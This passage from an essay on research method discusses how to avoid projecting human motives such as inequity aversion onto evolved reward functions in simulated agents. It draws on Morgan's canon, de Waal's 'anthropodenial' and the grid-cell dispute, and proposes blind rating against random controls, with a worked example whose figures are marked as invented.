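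Psychological words still have a place in the field. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, see much to gain from combining cognitive science with AI research on complex notions such as theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. They ask for careful and consistent communication when comparing artificial and biological intelligence. For a reward search, this means using "inequity aversion" for the same pattern in the agent as in the person, and not letting the term refer sometimes to a sign change in a formula and sometimes to the feeling of being cheated.

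### Morgan's canon and its critics

Animal researchers have argued about this problem for more than a century. In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough, a rule later called Morgan's canon. He later added that the rule allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

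Researchers who apply the canon to a reward function would call a weight "a bonus for company" until tests show that the agent prefers a particular companion. The canon works well when one explanation is a simpler version of the other, but it is less helpful when the explanations are simple in different ways. For example, an agent that feeds its neighbour out of concern needs one extra weight in its reward function and little learning. If it feeds its neighbour to get favours in return, it needs no extra weight but must learn how the neighbour responds. It isn't clear which explanation is "lower". The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has argued that researchers should drop the canon and accept whichever explanation the evidence supports.

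Frans de Waal warned of the opposite error of rejecting in advance any similarity between humans and other animals, and coined the word "anthropodenial" for it. He argued that when closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that the causes are alike too. On this view, a description of a chimpanzee's reconciliation that avoids all human terms may be less accurate than one that uses them.

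That argument depends on common ancestry, which people and simulated agents do not share, so it gives no reason to expect similar mechanisms. Similar functions are more plausible, because similar selection pressures can produce similar solutions independently, as they did with the wings of birds and insects. But each case needs its own evidence, and a simulation's selection pressures may be quite unlike those that shaped people.

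De Waal's warning still applies after testing. If a reward function passes every test for inequity aversion and the rival explanations fail, a critic who insists that it is "only a weight" is no longer being careful. The critic can still deny that the agent feels anything, but that is a separate claim. A good procedure therefore has to detect real matches as well as reject false ones.

### The dispute over grid cells

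Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about a claimed rediscovery. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that each fire at regularly spaced points, in a hexagonal pattern, as an animal moves around. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar patterns in artificial networks trained to keep track of their location. Nobody had programmed the pattern, so the result seemed to explain why brains have it.

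Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this kind of explanation in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*. They trained networks with a wide range of designs and found that most learned to track position but few developed grid cells. Much depended on how the researcher encoded the correct position during training. Grid cells did not appear in networks trained to output plain coordinates, but they did appear when the targets were suitably sized artificial "place cells" whose activity had a central peak surrounded by a trough. The size of these targets also determined the spacing of the grid. They concluded that researchers' design choices might explain the grid cells better than the navigation task did.

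Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed a theory of why such networks form grids, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that grid cells appeared reliably under the conditions their theory specified and were absent where it predicted, so the failures supported the theory and didn't necessarily make the result fragile.

The reply makes a strong case about when networks develop grid cells, but it does not establish that the brain meets those conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues questioned whether real place cells have the required shape. Later work made more of the assumptions explicit. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derived grid patterns from the requirements that actions have consistent effects across space, that firing is limited and never negative, and that the code is precise. In 2023, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others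 used a different training objective to train networks that produced grid cells with several spacings. Grid cells can therefore emerge from training, but researchers dispute what that explains.

A reward search raises the same two issues. An equality term in the reward formula is like the peak-and-trough targets, because it lets the search find inequity aversion by adjusting one number. The second issue is that if most networks that navigate successfully lack grid cells, successful navigation doesn't require them. A researcher who finds a social drive should likewise report how many equally fit reward functions lack it. If 30 reward functions reach nearly the highest fitness and only four contain the drive, the task doesn't explain why those four have it.

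### Procedures

These steps make it harder for a hopeful researcher to find a human motive in an arbitrary set of weights:

1. Before the search, write down the drive, its formula and the results that would count against it. For example: "We will report inequity aversion only if the response to the neighbour's payoff changes sign near equality, at a point that moves with the agent's own payoff, in at least 15 of 20 seeds." If the search produces an unexpected drive, treat the name as a guess and test it on new seeds.

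2. Use neutral names for weights until the tests are complete. McDermott's "G0034" is hard to remember, so a literal description may work better, such as "reward per unit of neighbour's food". Complete neutrality is impossible. As *AnthroScore* (2024) points out, human-like language is built into the way the field discusses its systems, including the verb "learn". "Reward" has the same problem.

3. Prepare a sheet for each evolved reward function, showing its output in a fixed set of situations. Prepare the same sheets for random reward functions with the same design and inputs, and scale all the outputs to the same average size so that evolved functions do not stand out. Add some sheets made from the drive formula itself, with noise, to check whether raters can recognise the drive when it is there.

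4. Give the sheets in random order to several people who know the psychology but took no part in the project. They should not know where each sheet came from or which drive the researcher hopes to find. Let them choose from a list of drives that includes "none of these".

5. Report how often the random reward functions earned a human label as well as how often the evolved ones did. Give the figures for each label separately.

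Research on artificial emotion has used human raters before. In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, a network learned eight emotional patterns from an agent's experiences, and human observers rated how pleasant, aroused and dominant each one seemed. The raters largely agreed, and their ratings fitted psychological accounts of emotion. Agreement between raters shows that a pattern gives people a consistent impression, but Heider and Simmel's triangles also did this, although they had no motives. The random sheets show how easily a reward function gives that impression without any selection.

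### A worked random-label check

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher runs a search with 20 seeds and names inequity aversion in advance as the drive of interest. Five raters judge the 20 evolved reward functions, 60 random ones and 10 made from the Fehr–Schmidt formula with noise. A label counts if at least three raters choose it.

| Source of the sheet | Sheets | Earned any human label | Earned "inequity aversion" |
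|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 20 | 14 (70%) | 9 (45%) |
| Random | 60 | 33 (55%) | 6 (10%) |
| Drive formula with noise | 10 | 9 (90%) | 8 (80%) |

Although 70% of the evolved reward functions resemble a human drive, so do 55% of the random ones. If evolved and random functions were equally likely to be labelled, at least 14 of the 47 labelled sheets would still come from evolved functions about 18% of the time. The 70% figure is therefore poor evidence that evolution found human motives.

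The result for inequity aversion is much stronger. If its 15 labels had fallen on the evolved and random sheets by chance, nine or more would be on evolved sheets only about 0.14% of the time. If the researcher had picked this drive from a list of six after seeing the results, a simple correction would multiply that probability by six, to a little under 1%.

Raters also make mistakes, so 45% is not the share of evolved functions that contain the drive. If *h* is how often raters recognise the drive when it is present and *f* is how often they see it when it is absent, the observed rate *o* implies a true share of

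$$s=\frac{o-f}{h-f}=\frac{0.45-0.10}{0.80-0.10}=0.5$$

or about 10 of the 20. This assumes that evolved functions without the drive fool raters as often as random ones do. The estimate is also rough because *h* comes from only 10 sheets. The 95% interval for 8 out of 10 runs from 49% to 94%, which would put the true share anywhere from about 40% to 90%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other two rates. More sheets made from the drive formula would narrow the range.

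The choice of random functions also matters, because fresh random weights don't show the effects of mutation without selection. Suppose the researcher adds 60 networks that mutated for as many generations as the evolved functions but without selection, and raters label 24 of them "inequity aversion". That is 40%, close to the 45% for the evolved functions. The raters would have been right to see the pattern, but there would be little reason to think that selection produced it.
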